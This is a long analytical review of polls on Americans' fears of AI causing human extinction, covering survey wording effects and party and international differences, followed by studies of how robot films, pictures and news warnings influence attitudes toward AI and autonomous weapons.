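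Polls can find nearly as many people who think an AI catastrophe is likely as people who are concerned about one. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 46% were concerned about it. Respondents may have taken "somewhat likely" as a modest claim, or they may have used both questions to express the same unease.

The "almost certain" answers in Politico's poll are hard to take literally. In surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the median American put the chance of human extinction from any cause within about a century at only 5%, although a minority gave very high numbers. Politico set no deadline, which makes a high answer more reasonable. But on a verbal scale, someone who is simply very frightened or very angry with AI companies might also choose the top answer.

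The headline figures combine fear of people misusing AI with fear of AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing it. CBS News found that a majority worried about AI acting on its own. The two results are compatible because many people worry about both, and Quinnipiac made them choose. The 73% figure therefore overstates how many Americans fear losing control of AI, because many of those respondents probably had terrorists or governments in mind.

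### Polling in the middle of an alarm

The September polls could have been taken when the public was unusually anxious. Neither Politico's question about destroying humanity nor Quinnipiac's about human survival has an earlier result with the same wording, so there is no way to tell how much the warnings added to public fear.

Quinnipiac did repeat one question. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September, after the warnings, 53% did. So the warnings did not make people more negative about AI in general. They could still have raised fear of extinction, because someone who hears a researcher predict disaster can start to fear it and still find a chatbot useful at work.

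In Politico's poll, about half of respondents believed that AI leaders who talk about AI killing humanity mean it, and 26% thought such talk was marketing.

Polls from 2023 onward give some idea of how long such a mood lasts. In early April 2023, days after the open letter, 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. YouGov asked a new sample the same question shortly afterwards, and support was 61%. The second poll also ordered its questions differently and covered only citizens, so the drop may not be entirely due to people becoming less worried. Concern about extinction fell gradually from 46% to 36% over the following 20 months.

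However, concern had already risen back to 45% by the start of April 2026, five months before the September warnings, so those warnings did not cause that rise.

### Slowing down or stopping

The same polls asked what AI companies should do, and the results depended heavily on the options offered. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for the pace of AI development in the United States, 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow development down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it.

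Politico offered respondents a starker choice: 48% thought AI was already "good enough" and wanted a pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025) had reported that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. The institute campaigns for such measures and so had an interest in a high number, but its result is not far from the 57% to 61% that YouGov had found for a six-month pause.

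Support for stopping ranges from 30% to nearly two-thirds. The low figure comes from Quinnipiac's poll, which also let people choose a slowdown. Many Americans seem to want AI to slow down, and will support a pause if that is the only option offered. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% wanted to either slow or stop, which is consistent with YouGov's finding in May that 71% thought AI was moving too fast.

Opinion is more divided by party on whether to pause AI development than on whether AI is dangerous. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. Harris voters favoured pausing over continuing by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were almost evenly split, at 44% to 40%.

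None of these questions mentioned what respondents would have to give up. Quinnipiac came closest when it asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", which 86% supported. Slower progress in chatbots is a small sacrifice for most people. Downs's theory implies that they might find it harder to accept falling behind China or losing pension savings.

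### Outside the United States

Few pollsters outside the United States regularly ask about AI and extinction, so international comparisons mostly concern worry about AI in general. In a 2019 survey of eight countries by Kelley and colleagues, worry was more common in rich countries such as Australia, Canada and the United States, while excitement was more common in Brazil, India and Nigeria.

In 2025 Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. Americans were among the most worried, with 50% saying they were more concerned than excited, and South Koreans were the least worried, at 16%.

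Brazil had become one of the more worried countries, with about half of Brazilians more concerned than excited about AI, similar to the shares in the United States and Italy. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, because Kelley and colleagues questioned people online and let them answer in their own words. Online samples in poorer countries tend to include too many educated city-dwellers, who may have been more enthusiastic about AI in 2019 than other Brazilians. Still, the idea that only rich countries worry about AI no longer fits the data.

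Films probably don't explain such differences. South Koreans have seen many Hollywood films about killer robots, yet they worry far less than Americans do. Pew's survey left out China, the other leading developer of AI, which is a serious gap in judging whether the public in both the US and China would support an agreement to slow down.

YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in September 2026, after a week of warnings that seem to have affected British opinion. YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". This question is about belief, so its results are not comparable with the American figures on concern.

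### The public and the experts

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public. In 2024, Pew put the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 people who work on or study AI. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. In Germany, Brauner and colleagues also found that academic AI experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did.

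Many experts think the fear of extinction has some basis. In the 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Many of the same people expected AI to do more good than harm. The two views are compatible, just as a surgeon can expect an operation to succeed and still warn the patient that one in ten people die from it.

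Changing the wording of the question moved the experts' answers by 13 points, so even people who know the field give unstable answers. Nobody really knows the chance of extinction from AI, so researchers have to make up a number on the spot, much as the general public does.

AI researchers and the American public are closer on what to do about AI than their general attitudes suggest. More than half of the AI researchers in the November 2026 survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems, compared with 77% of Americans in Quinnipiac's poll, though the surveys used different questions. The researchers' answer is the more surprising of the two because their jobs depend on AI development continuing.

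### Whether people mean what they tell pollsters

A sceptic could reply that all these polls record shallow opinions, because most people have never thought about AI ending humanity until a pollster brings it up. They may then choose whatever answer the wording favours, or say they are concerned because it sounds more responsible than saying they are not.

There is some evidence that naming a cause makes people more likely to say they are worried about human extinction. In April 2023, YouGov asked people how worried they were about the human race ending, without giving a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also fear that humanity will end.

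SCIMEP's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), from a research group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports that 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Both are probably true, so this common example of contradictory opinions is weaker than it looks. Fewer people agreed when the statements really were opposites, with 45.4% saying AI would make life better for the average person and 34.9% saying it would make life worse.

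People's views about AI also don't form a clear picture of the future. In YouGov's poll from spring 2026, 54% thought AI was already more intelligent than people or at least somewhat likely to become so. Yet only 28% expected AI to be better than professionals at scientific research in ten years, hardly more than the 26% who thought it already was. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, because the first question had no deadline, but they suggest that most Americans who say they fear AI are not picturing machines that rapidly become too capable for people to control.

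Against this, YouGov has checked whether its result depends on the way it asks. Critics of the first poll in April 2023 pointed out that the question on extinction came straight after one about the open letter, which quoted fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 citizens on 7–11 April that removed the problem:

- It moved the question about a pause to after the questions about extinction.
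- It started with extinction in general, then listed AI with eight other possible causes.
- It asked how likely each cause was, and skipped the question about concern for anyone who thought AI could not possibly end humanity. One in ten people did.

The result was again 46%. The match may be partly coincidence, since the screening should have lowered concern and the list of disasters may have raised it. But if the first result had come mainly from the quotation about profound risks, removing the quotation should have visibly changed the result. YouGov also randomly assigned people to three wordings of the question about a pause. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the letter's argument and 60% with arguments from both sides. With about 330 people per version, differences that small could be chance.

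The list of nine causes lets us estimate how many people will say they are worried about anything. One in ten Americans were concerned about every item, including an alien invasion. If we ignore their answers, concern about AI falls from 46% to 36%. A stricter method ignores the answers of all 25% who were concerned about aliens. At least 21% of Americans, or tens of millions of people, would still be worried about AI. The share is probably higher, because some of the people who feared aliens must have been unconcerned about AI.

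YouGov's "not sure" option should also reduce answers from people who have no opinion. In 2026, 22% of Americans without a college degree chose it for the question on extinction, compared with 10% of graduates. In the same poll, far more people were very concerned about misleading fake videos (63%) and a decline of human oversight in decision-making (57%) than about the end of the human race (18%). If respondents had simply agreed with everything, these figures would be closer together. The worry about human oversight is also close to researchers' warnings that people could gradually give up control, although few respondents may have connected it with extinction.

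Steady totals are weaker evidence of settled views than they seem. If everyone answered by tossing a coin, about half would say they were concerned in every poll. To tell whether views are settled, pollsters would have to question the same people again some months later and see how many gave the same answer. YouGov's trend compares different samples, so the 45% who were concerned in 2026 could be a fixed group of worried people, or part of a much larger group who are worried on some days and not on others.

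## Studies of whether films and news change opinions about AI

Polls can show how worried people are about AI, but not whether films or news made them worried. Some researchers have looked for such effects by comparing people who watch and read different things, and others by randomly assigning what people see.

### Viewers of robot films

In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) found that people who had seen more robot films had warmer attitudes toward robots, the opposite of what we would expect if films taught people to fear machines. The researchers asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen, and gave them a standard questionnaire about negative attitudes toward robots. The correlation was 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in attitudes. When the researchers examined each film separately, only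 *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E* had a clear link with attitudes. All three have friendly robots, and people who had seen them were slightly warmer toward robots. The frightening films had no clear link in either direction.

This does not show that robot films make people like robots, because someone who already loves gadgets is more likely to see *I, Robot* and would probably like robots without it. Riek and colleagues pointed this out. Their sample makes the problem worse, because 132 of the participants were at an immersive cinema event in London where the audience dressed up and explored sets from *Blade Runner*. People who pay for that are probably keener on films than most.

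Researchers also disagree about which films are frightening. Riek and colleagues classed *A.I.* with *The Terminator* as a film that portrays robots negatively. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) listed the robots in *A.I.* among the screen AIs that are helpful or even heroic. The second description better fits David, the film's robot boy, but a viewer who mostly remembered the swimming-pool scene might prefer the first.

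To account better for people's existing attitudes, Brewer and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and questioned 1,205 of them again about six months later. Both times they asked about support for developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4. They could then test whether people's viewing and reading habits in March predicted how their scores had changed by the autumn.

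Watching science fiction did not predict any change on its own, but following technology news did. People who followed it nearly every day became about 0.3 points more supportive of AI than people who rarely did. The researchers attribute this to news coverage of AI, which was mostly favourable at the time. In a sample of 114 news stories from those months, 55% presented AI as a source of progress and 33% as a danger. This is stronger evidence than a single survey would provide, but people who follow technology news may also try new products sooner, and could have warmed to AI for that reason.

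Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits, though the results were confusing. Among people who followed technology news regularly, keen viewers of science fiction were later more supportive of AI than non-viewers (2.89 to 2.30). Among keen viewers, however, those who often talked about technology were later much less supportive than those who never did (1.77 to 2.65). Brewer and colleagues had predicted only the first pattern. To explain the second, they suggest that frightening films give people more to talk about than friendly ones. Together, these combinations explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in later attitudes, so they are a weak basis for any theory about films.

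The first survey also asked what came to mind when people thought about AI. About 13% mentioned some danger, 9% progress and 11% science fiction. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely to name a film or programme, but no more likely than others to mention danger. Respondents mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet 35 times and *A.I.* 12 times. The figure for *A.I.* is less certain, because the two people who classified the answers agreed less often about it than about the other films, and someone who wrote "artificial intelligence" may have been repeating the question.

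### Stories people already know

*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reports a British survey that can be used to compare how familiar people are with stories about AI and how they feel about them. The survey presented 1,078 people with eight common ideas about what AI might do, four meant as hopes and four as fears. Those who had heard of AI said whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, how likely they thought it was to come true, and whether it made them feel concerned or excited.

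| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Thought it likely | Were concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make people too reliant on machines and replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 35% | 51% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 48% | 13% |
| Let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 30% | 45% |
| Provide smarter weapons for the military | 30% | 42% | 34% |
| Meet people's desires so well that they prefer it to human company | 20% | 18% | 51% |
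| Let people live forever | 19% | 19% | 21% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 18% | 30% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 12% | 38% |

People tended to find familiar ideas more likely, with a correlation of about 0.8 across the eight rows. But familiarity had almost no relationship with concern (about 0.03). Only one in five people had heard the idea that we might come to prefer AI to human company, yet half found it worrying. This suggests that a single sentence in a survey can be enough to alarm people about an idea, without years of films.

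Eight ideas are too few to support firm conclusions. Familiarity and perceived likelihood may be linked because hearing a story often makes it seem more plausible, or because writers tell plausible stories more often. The survey also grouped the media with conversation, so it cannot separate the effect of films from that of newspapers or friends.

When Cave and colleagues asked people to explain AI to a friend, a quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Six of the 14 named *A.I.* and two named *The Terminator*. The researchers rightly considered these numbers too small to support any conclusion, but they fit the American results, in which few people named a film without prompting.

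### Words and pictures

Experiments avoid the problem of people choosing what they watch, and several have concerned autonomous weapons. Charli Carpenter polled 1,000 Americans to find out whether the phrase "killer robots" frightens people, and reported the results on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Half answered questions about "robotic weapons" and "autonomous weapons", and the other half about "lethal robots" and "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons, and nearly 40% were strongly opposed.

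With 500 people in each group, the poll could have missed a difference of up to about six percentage points, but it rules out the idea that the slogan created most of the opposition. The results also showed no sign that the phrase makes the subject seem silly, which one reader of the blog had feared.

Carpenter and Kevin Young then tested whether reminding people of films affected their opinions about the weapons, in a survey they describe on Good Authority. They gave 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered this before the questions about weapons and half afterwards. The reminder had no significant effect overall, but people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons than others, and the gap was wider among those who got the film question first.

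The effect on heavy viewers is the best experimental evidence that films can affect opinion about machines, but it is less solid than the overall result. Heavy viewers were only a small part of the sample, and researchers who look at enough subgroups will eventually find an effect in one by chance. The reminder was also stronger for heavy viewers, because a list of films brings back more stories for someone who has seen eight of them than for someone who has seen none. Showing everyone the same clip would be a fairer test.

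Heavy viewers' opposition to these weapons is compatible with the warm attitudes that Riek and colleagues found among people who had seen many robot films, since a person can like the idea of a robot housekeeper and still oppose a robot that chooses whom to shoot.

When Carpenter and Young asked people to explain their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. The researchers concluded that most opposition comes from genuine concerns about the weapons. That seems likely, though people can forget where a fear came from.

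Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested the effect of pictures, including some from films, using the same March 2020 survey of 1,936 Americans. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some also read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, some that it could "spell the end of humanity", some both and some neither. The researchers separately assigned people to see either no picture or one of three kinds: the logos and devices of everyday assistants such as Siri, two friendly-looking robots, or menacing film AIs (a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron from the *Avengers* films).

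On the scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence, 2.41 among those who read the warning, and 2.50 among those who read neither. The group that read neither did not differ clearly from either of the others. A randomly chosen person from the hopeful group would be more supportive than one from the warned group only about 55% of the time.

The pictures had no overall effect, but combinations of pictures and text affected support. It was highest among people who saw Siri and Alexa with the hopeful sentence (2.70) and lowest among those who saw the film villains with the warning (2.22). Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people were unsure how to interpret a picture without an accompanying sentence. However, these two groups were the most extreme of 16, each with only about 120 people, so the gap between them probably overstates the true effect.

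Statements about what a weapon can do seem to matter more than labels or pictures. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Michael Horowitz replied to Carpenter that support for the weapons rises when researchers present them as more necessary. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a 2023 experiment, 999 Americans read about a commander fighting insurgents under a United Nations mandate and chose between a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one. Most preferred human control by default, but support moved quickly toward the autonomous drone when the scenario gave it even a slightly lower risk of hitting the wrong target. Telling people that an officer would be responsible for any mistakes did not increase support.

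Many people who oppose killer robots seem to be worried about accidents, and change their minds if they learn that the machine causes fewer, so opposition to these weapons is not simply a reaction to *The Terminator*.

### Watching a whole film

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues used complete films rather than a sentence or a still picture. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief who is losing his memory befriends the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about journalists and a man who says he can travel through time, and has nothing to do with robots. The two films came out the same summer, had the same audience rating on IMDb, and absorbed the students equally.

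Afterwards, the students who had seen *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what a care robot could do, by a full point on a five-point scale. About two weeks later, the difference was almost the same (0.97 points). But the film did not make the students significantly more willing to use such a robot at either time.

Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect, in which the film gave people a clearer idea of the robots, people with a clearer idea found robots more compatible with their values, and those people were more willing to use one. Random assignment supports only the first step. Students who already liked robots may have found it easier to imagine what a robot would do, which would produce the other two links regardless of the film.

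The sample was also so small that the experiment could have missed an effect on willingness of about half a point in either direction. Most of the students were women in their early twenties, who had little reason to think about care in old age. Because the film's robot is friendly, the experiment cannot show whether *The Terminator* makes viewers afraid. The experiment's most useful result is that a film can teach people what a technology might look like without changing whether they want it.

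### Warnings in the news

News stories can be more persuasive than films because readers know they are meant to be true. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI threatening humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the news would differ between groups in subject but not in writing quality.

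The five headlines about extinction made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, where the effect was 0.31 points and could have been due to chance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test a common criticism of AI risk advocates, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which is consistent with no effect. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more likely to cause present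 harms than existential ones.

In the third experiment, people also rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, about the same as that of present harms. This is strange if they took the question literally, since human extinction would be far worse than a harm such as biased software. Perhaps many people gave any serious harm a high score, which left little room on the scale to rate extinction higher.

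*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post by someone who takes extinction seriously, welcomed the result. The author objected to Hoes calling these fears "sci-fi doom" on social media, but said the phrase at least showed she was not biased in favour of the finding. The experiments do not fully settle the dispute, though. A person can rate both dangers highly, but newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time. Talk of extinction could crowd out other harms there even if readers remained worried about both.

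Campaigners have also tested which warnings work best. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. One of their explanations is that reminders of death make people defensive, so they avoid the subject or cling to what they already believe. This idea, called terror management theory, is less secure than it once seemed, because 21 laboratories repeated one of its classic experiments and did not find the effect. Another of their explanations, which does not depend on that theory, is that most people know someone who has lost a job or worry about a child, while nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

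A longer argument may change opinions more than a headline does. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a March 2026 talk at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who wrote the book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same questions before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

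The average answer rose by only about 6 percentage points, although the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. The shift was largest among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before; 60% of them gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher answer, and two gave a lower one.

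The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and even before the talk their median estimate was about ten times that of AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. There was no control group, people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may want to agree with him, and Soares was reporting on the effect of his own talk. Still, the difference between newcomers and experts makes sense, because people who already know an argument learn less from hearing it again. If so, the first big wave of AI warnings should change more minds than later ones.

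In the future, warnings may come as stories written for one reader. In experiments reported in *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI system to write personal scenarios about policy risks that would normally seem remote. This made the risks feel closer, even to people who disliked AI. Despite this, the first study found no clear change in attitudes. In the second, attitudes changed by roughly 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations, depending on the comparison, which is several times the effect of the sentences that Bingaman and colleagues used.

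### Films about nuclear war and climate change

Films about other disasters offer a useful comparison, because researchers surveyed their audiences at the time. *The Day After* showed a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million Americans watched it when ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983, and both supporters and opponents of nuclear disarmament expected it to change public opinion.

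*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, changed opinions much less than expected. William Adams and colleagues polled Americans by telephone just before and just after the broadcast and found hardly any change in their views on nuclear policy. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed the same people before and after, and found only modest effects. One likely reason is that Americans already knew nuclear war would be terrible. Viewers could also conclude either that the country needed fewer missiles or that it needed more to deter the Soviet Union.

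Trippenbach and colleagues still think the film mobilised people. This is compatible with the surveys, because a film can make people think about a danger more often without changing what they want the government to do. They argue that films about AI have a harder task because AI has no equivalent to Hiroshima, which schoolchildren in 1983 learned about, or to the burning cities of the Second World War, which many adults then remembered.

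President Ronald Reagan saw the film at Camp David about a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that banned a class of nuclear missiles. The film may have influenced him, but so did Soviet politics, his advisers and his own long-standing dislike of nuclear weapons. If it did, an opinion poll would not have detected the effect, because it came through a single viewer.

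In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), climate change brings on a new ice age within days. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans a few weeks after its release and found that 83% of viewers were at least somewhat concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. About half of the viewers said the film had made them more worried. Some of the 11-point gap must reflect who chose to see the film. Only about a tenth of adults saw it in cinemas, so even if the film caused the whole gap, it would have raised concern nationally by about one point, too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

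Thomas Lowe and colleagues surveyed cinema-goers in Britain and found that the film made them more worried about climate change and more eager to do something about it. But it also made them less likely to believe that climate change would cause extreme events, perhaps because the film's version was so exaggerated. In discussion groups about a month later, the extra concern seemed to have faded, and most people treated the film as entertainment.

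This is the clearest evidence that a film can raise concern about a danger and also make it seem like fantasy, as some campaigners fear *The Terminator* has done for AI. The finding may not apply to AI in the same way. British viewers in 2004 already had some idea of what scientists expected from climate change, so they could recognise an exaggeration, whereas someone who watched *The Terminator* in 1984 had little to compare it with.

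### One viewing and a lifetime of stories

The effects in these studies are mostly small, and few researchers checked whether they lasted. Appel and colleagues found that students retained what they had learned about robots after two weeks, while the worry that Lowe and colleagues measured seems to have faded within about a month. That difference is plausible, because people can remember what a robot does long after they forget how a film made them feel.

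How quickly an effect fades may matter more than how large it is. Suppose each film about dangerous AI raises a person's worry by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and half of any extra worry disappears each month. If someone watches one such film a month, their extra worry will eventually level off at 4 points just after each film and 2 just before the next. If the worry never faded, the same person would gain 24 points in the first year. Researchers who measure worry only once, a few minutes after the film, cannot distinguish between these cases.

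Another difficulty is that almost everyone in the control groups had already grown up with stories about robots, so the experiments measured the effect of one more story. In the same way, showing half of a group one more Coca-Cola advertisement would barely change how many of them had heard of the drink, even though advertising is a large part of why they know it.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst quoted by ICDS (2018), an Estonian research centre, wonders how the debate on autonomous weapons would have gone if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. No experiment can remove those films from people's memories. Researchers could partly answer his question by paying a random group of teenagers, who have seen fewer of them, to watch one AI film a month for a year, and another group to watch films about something else. They would ask both groups about AI at the end of the year and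 again a year later.

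## How urgent people think the risk is

In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Polls like that ask about one danger at a time, so people don't have to rank their concerns. When pollsters ask what matters most, very few people choose AI.

### The most important problem

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, then sorts the answers into categories. The results table in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no category for AI. The closest, "Advancement of computers/technology", got 1% in October 2026, compared with 26% for government and 17% for inflation. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 people, so 1% is about ten people. The category also got 1% in August, so the AI researchers' warnings in September had no visible effect.

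The technology category is only a rough measure of concern about AI. Some of those ten people may have meant smartphones or social media, and someone afraid of losing a job to AI may have answered "unemployment", which belongs in a different category.

Everyday problems still lead when people can give more answers. In December 2025 AP-NORC (2025), a polling partnership that includes the Associated Press, asked 1,146 American adults to name the five most important problems for the government to work on. The most common answers were the economy, immigration, personal finances and health care. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) similarly lists the economy, work, governance and safety as the main concerns across 107 countries. Americans put politics first, as did people in only eight other countries, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but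 not America's* (2026).

Far more people choose AI as an important issue when a poll lists it as an option. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from 8–12 October in which 35% of adults named AI among the most important issues for their vote. But people could choose several issues, and far more chose the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%). When The Argument limited voters to two issues that summer, only 6% chose AI. Many Americans therefore seem to consider AI important, but few rank it near the top. Even the 35% must include people who were thinking of jobs, electricity bills or fake videos.

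A poll can also understate concern about an issue by leaving it off the list of choices. Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026) describes a February poll that offered likely voters eight issues, none of them AI. About 95% chose one of the eight, but some of the people who chose the economy might have chosen AI if it had been listed. A SmarterArticles blog post, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), treats AI's absence from a Gallup list of 16 worries as a sign that Americans do not raise the subject themselves. But Gallup wrote the list, so respondents had no chance to raise it. Gallup's open question is much better evidence for the same conclusion.

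Politicians may underestimate even the modest priority voters give AI. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November. Of these staff, 93% picked inflation and the cost of living, while 6% picked AI and data centres. Legislators who share this view of voters have little reason to spend time on AI.

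### Nuclear war, climate change and pandemics

Other possible causes of catastrophe also rank very low. In Gallup's October 2026 results, 2% named the fear of war, 1% named the environment or climate change, and less than 0.5% named diseases. AI therefore ranks about as low as dangers that have been familiar for decades.

People express much more concern about these dangers when asked about them directly. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 66% of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race and 46% were concerned about AI doing so, yet hardly anyone names either danger as the country's main problem. The comparison is loose because the polls are more than three years apart and "fear of war" includes wars without nuclear weapons.

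Gallup asks about "this country today", which also lowers the share of people who name any of these dangers. Asking about the world's future problems, as Yeager and colleagues did, might raise AI's share as much as it raised global warming's.

### When people expect dangerous AI

Many questions about extinction do not separate people who expect disaster by 2030 from those who expect dangerous AI in 2090. Politico asked about AI "eventually" destroying humanity, and Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked what would happen "at some point in the future". Someone who expects the danger in 2090 can be very afraid of it and still sensibly worry first about more immediate problems, such as this year's rent.

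A short forecast for artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI as versatile as a person, is a poor guide to when people expect AI to become dangerous. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes to AI, surveyed Americans in 2023 and found a median forecast of only two years. But in YouGov's poll from spring 2026, only 28% thought AI would be better than professionals at scientific research in ten years. People probably set a low bar for "general intelligence", and many in the 2023 survey had just tried ChatGPT and may have thought it nearly qualified.

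The warnings of September 2026 included dates. Evan Hubinger's estimate covered the next decade. According to SmarterArticles, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, told the BBC that the worst case was about two years away. If people gave AI low priority mainly because the danger seemed remote, these warnings should have led some of them to give it higher priority. Gallup's technology category stayed at 1%, but a category that small can't show a slight rise. Many people also may not have heard the dates or believed them.

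National averages cannot show whether people who expect dangerous AI sooner also give it higher priority. Researchers would need to ask the same people for both a date and a ranking. Even a strong link would be hard to interpret, because people already alarmed about AI may give an early date to express that alarm.

### People who fear AI and use it

The Yahoo/YouGov survey of 23 to 27 October 2025 covered 1,770 American adults. Of these, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Of all respondents, 58% had used a chatbot, and 85% of those users found chatbots helpful.

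SmarterArticles concludes from these figures that the public believes machines may destroy it, then "goes to work, and uses the machines". But the people who fear AI and the people who use it could be largely different. Since 58% and 53% add up to 111%, between 11% and 53% of adults must be in both groups. Only a third of chatbot users, or about 19% of adults, used one frequently or every day, and the totals do not prove that any of them expected AI to destroy humanity. The overlap between fear and use is probably well above the minimum, though, because in 2023 YouGov found that concern about extinction was more common among regular users of AI than among people who never used it.

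The figures for fear may also be too high. The answers to each prediction add up to 100%, which leaves no room for people who were unsure. And 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least 24% of adults must have agreed with both this and the prediction that AI would become "so intellectually advanced" that humans could not control it. Many respondents probably judged each sentence on its own, although a person could defend holding both views.

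More Americans are using AI, but few expect it to be good for society. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and Pew puts daily use at 24%. Only 16% expect AI to have a positive effect on society, according to Gizmodo's *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society*.

Using ChatGPT is weak evidence that a person's fear of AI is insincere. Someone who gives it up loses a useful tool without delaying dangerous AI. People who worry about climate change still drive to work for much the same reason. Some workers may also have little choice, since Pew Research Center found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work.

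People also judge AI's effect on their own lives separately from its effect on humanity. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 47% expected AI to be mostly negative for humanity, but only 32% expected the same for their own lives. Someone can find a chatbot helpful for writing a letter to the bank and still think the technology will have terrible consequences.

### Protests

Joining a protest takes more effort than answering a survey, and few people have protested about AI risk. On 28 February 2026, about 300 people, or about one for every 30,000 Londoners, marched past the London offices of leading AI companies. The campaign group PauseAI called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety.

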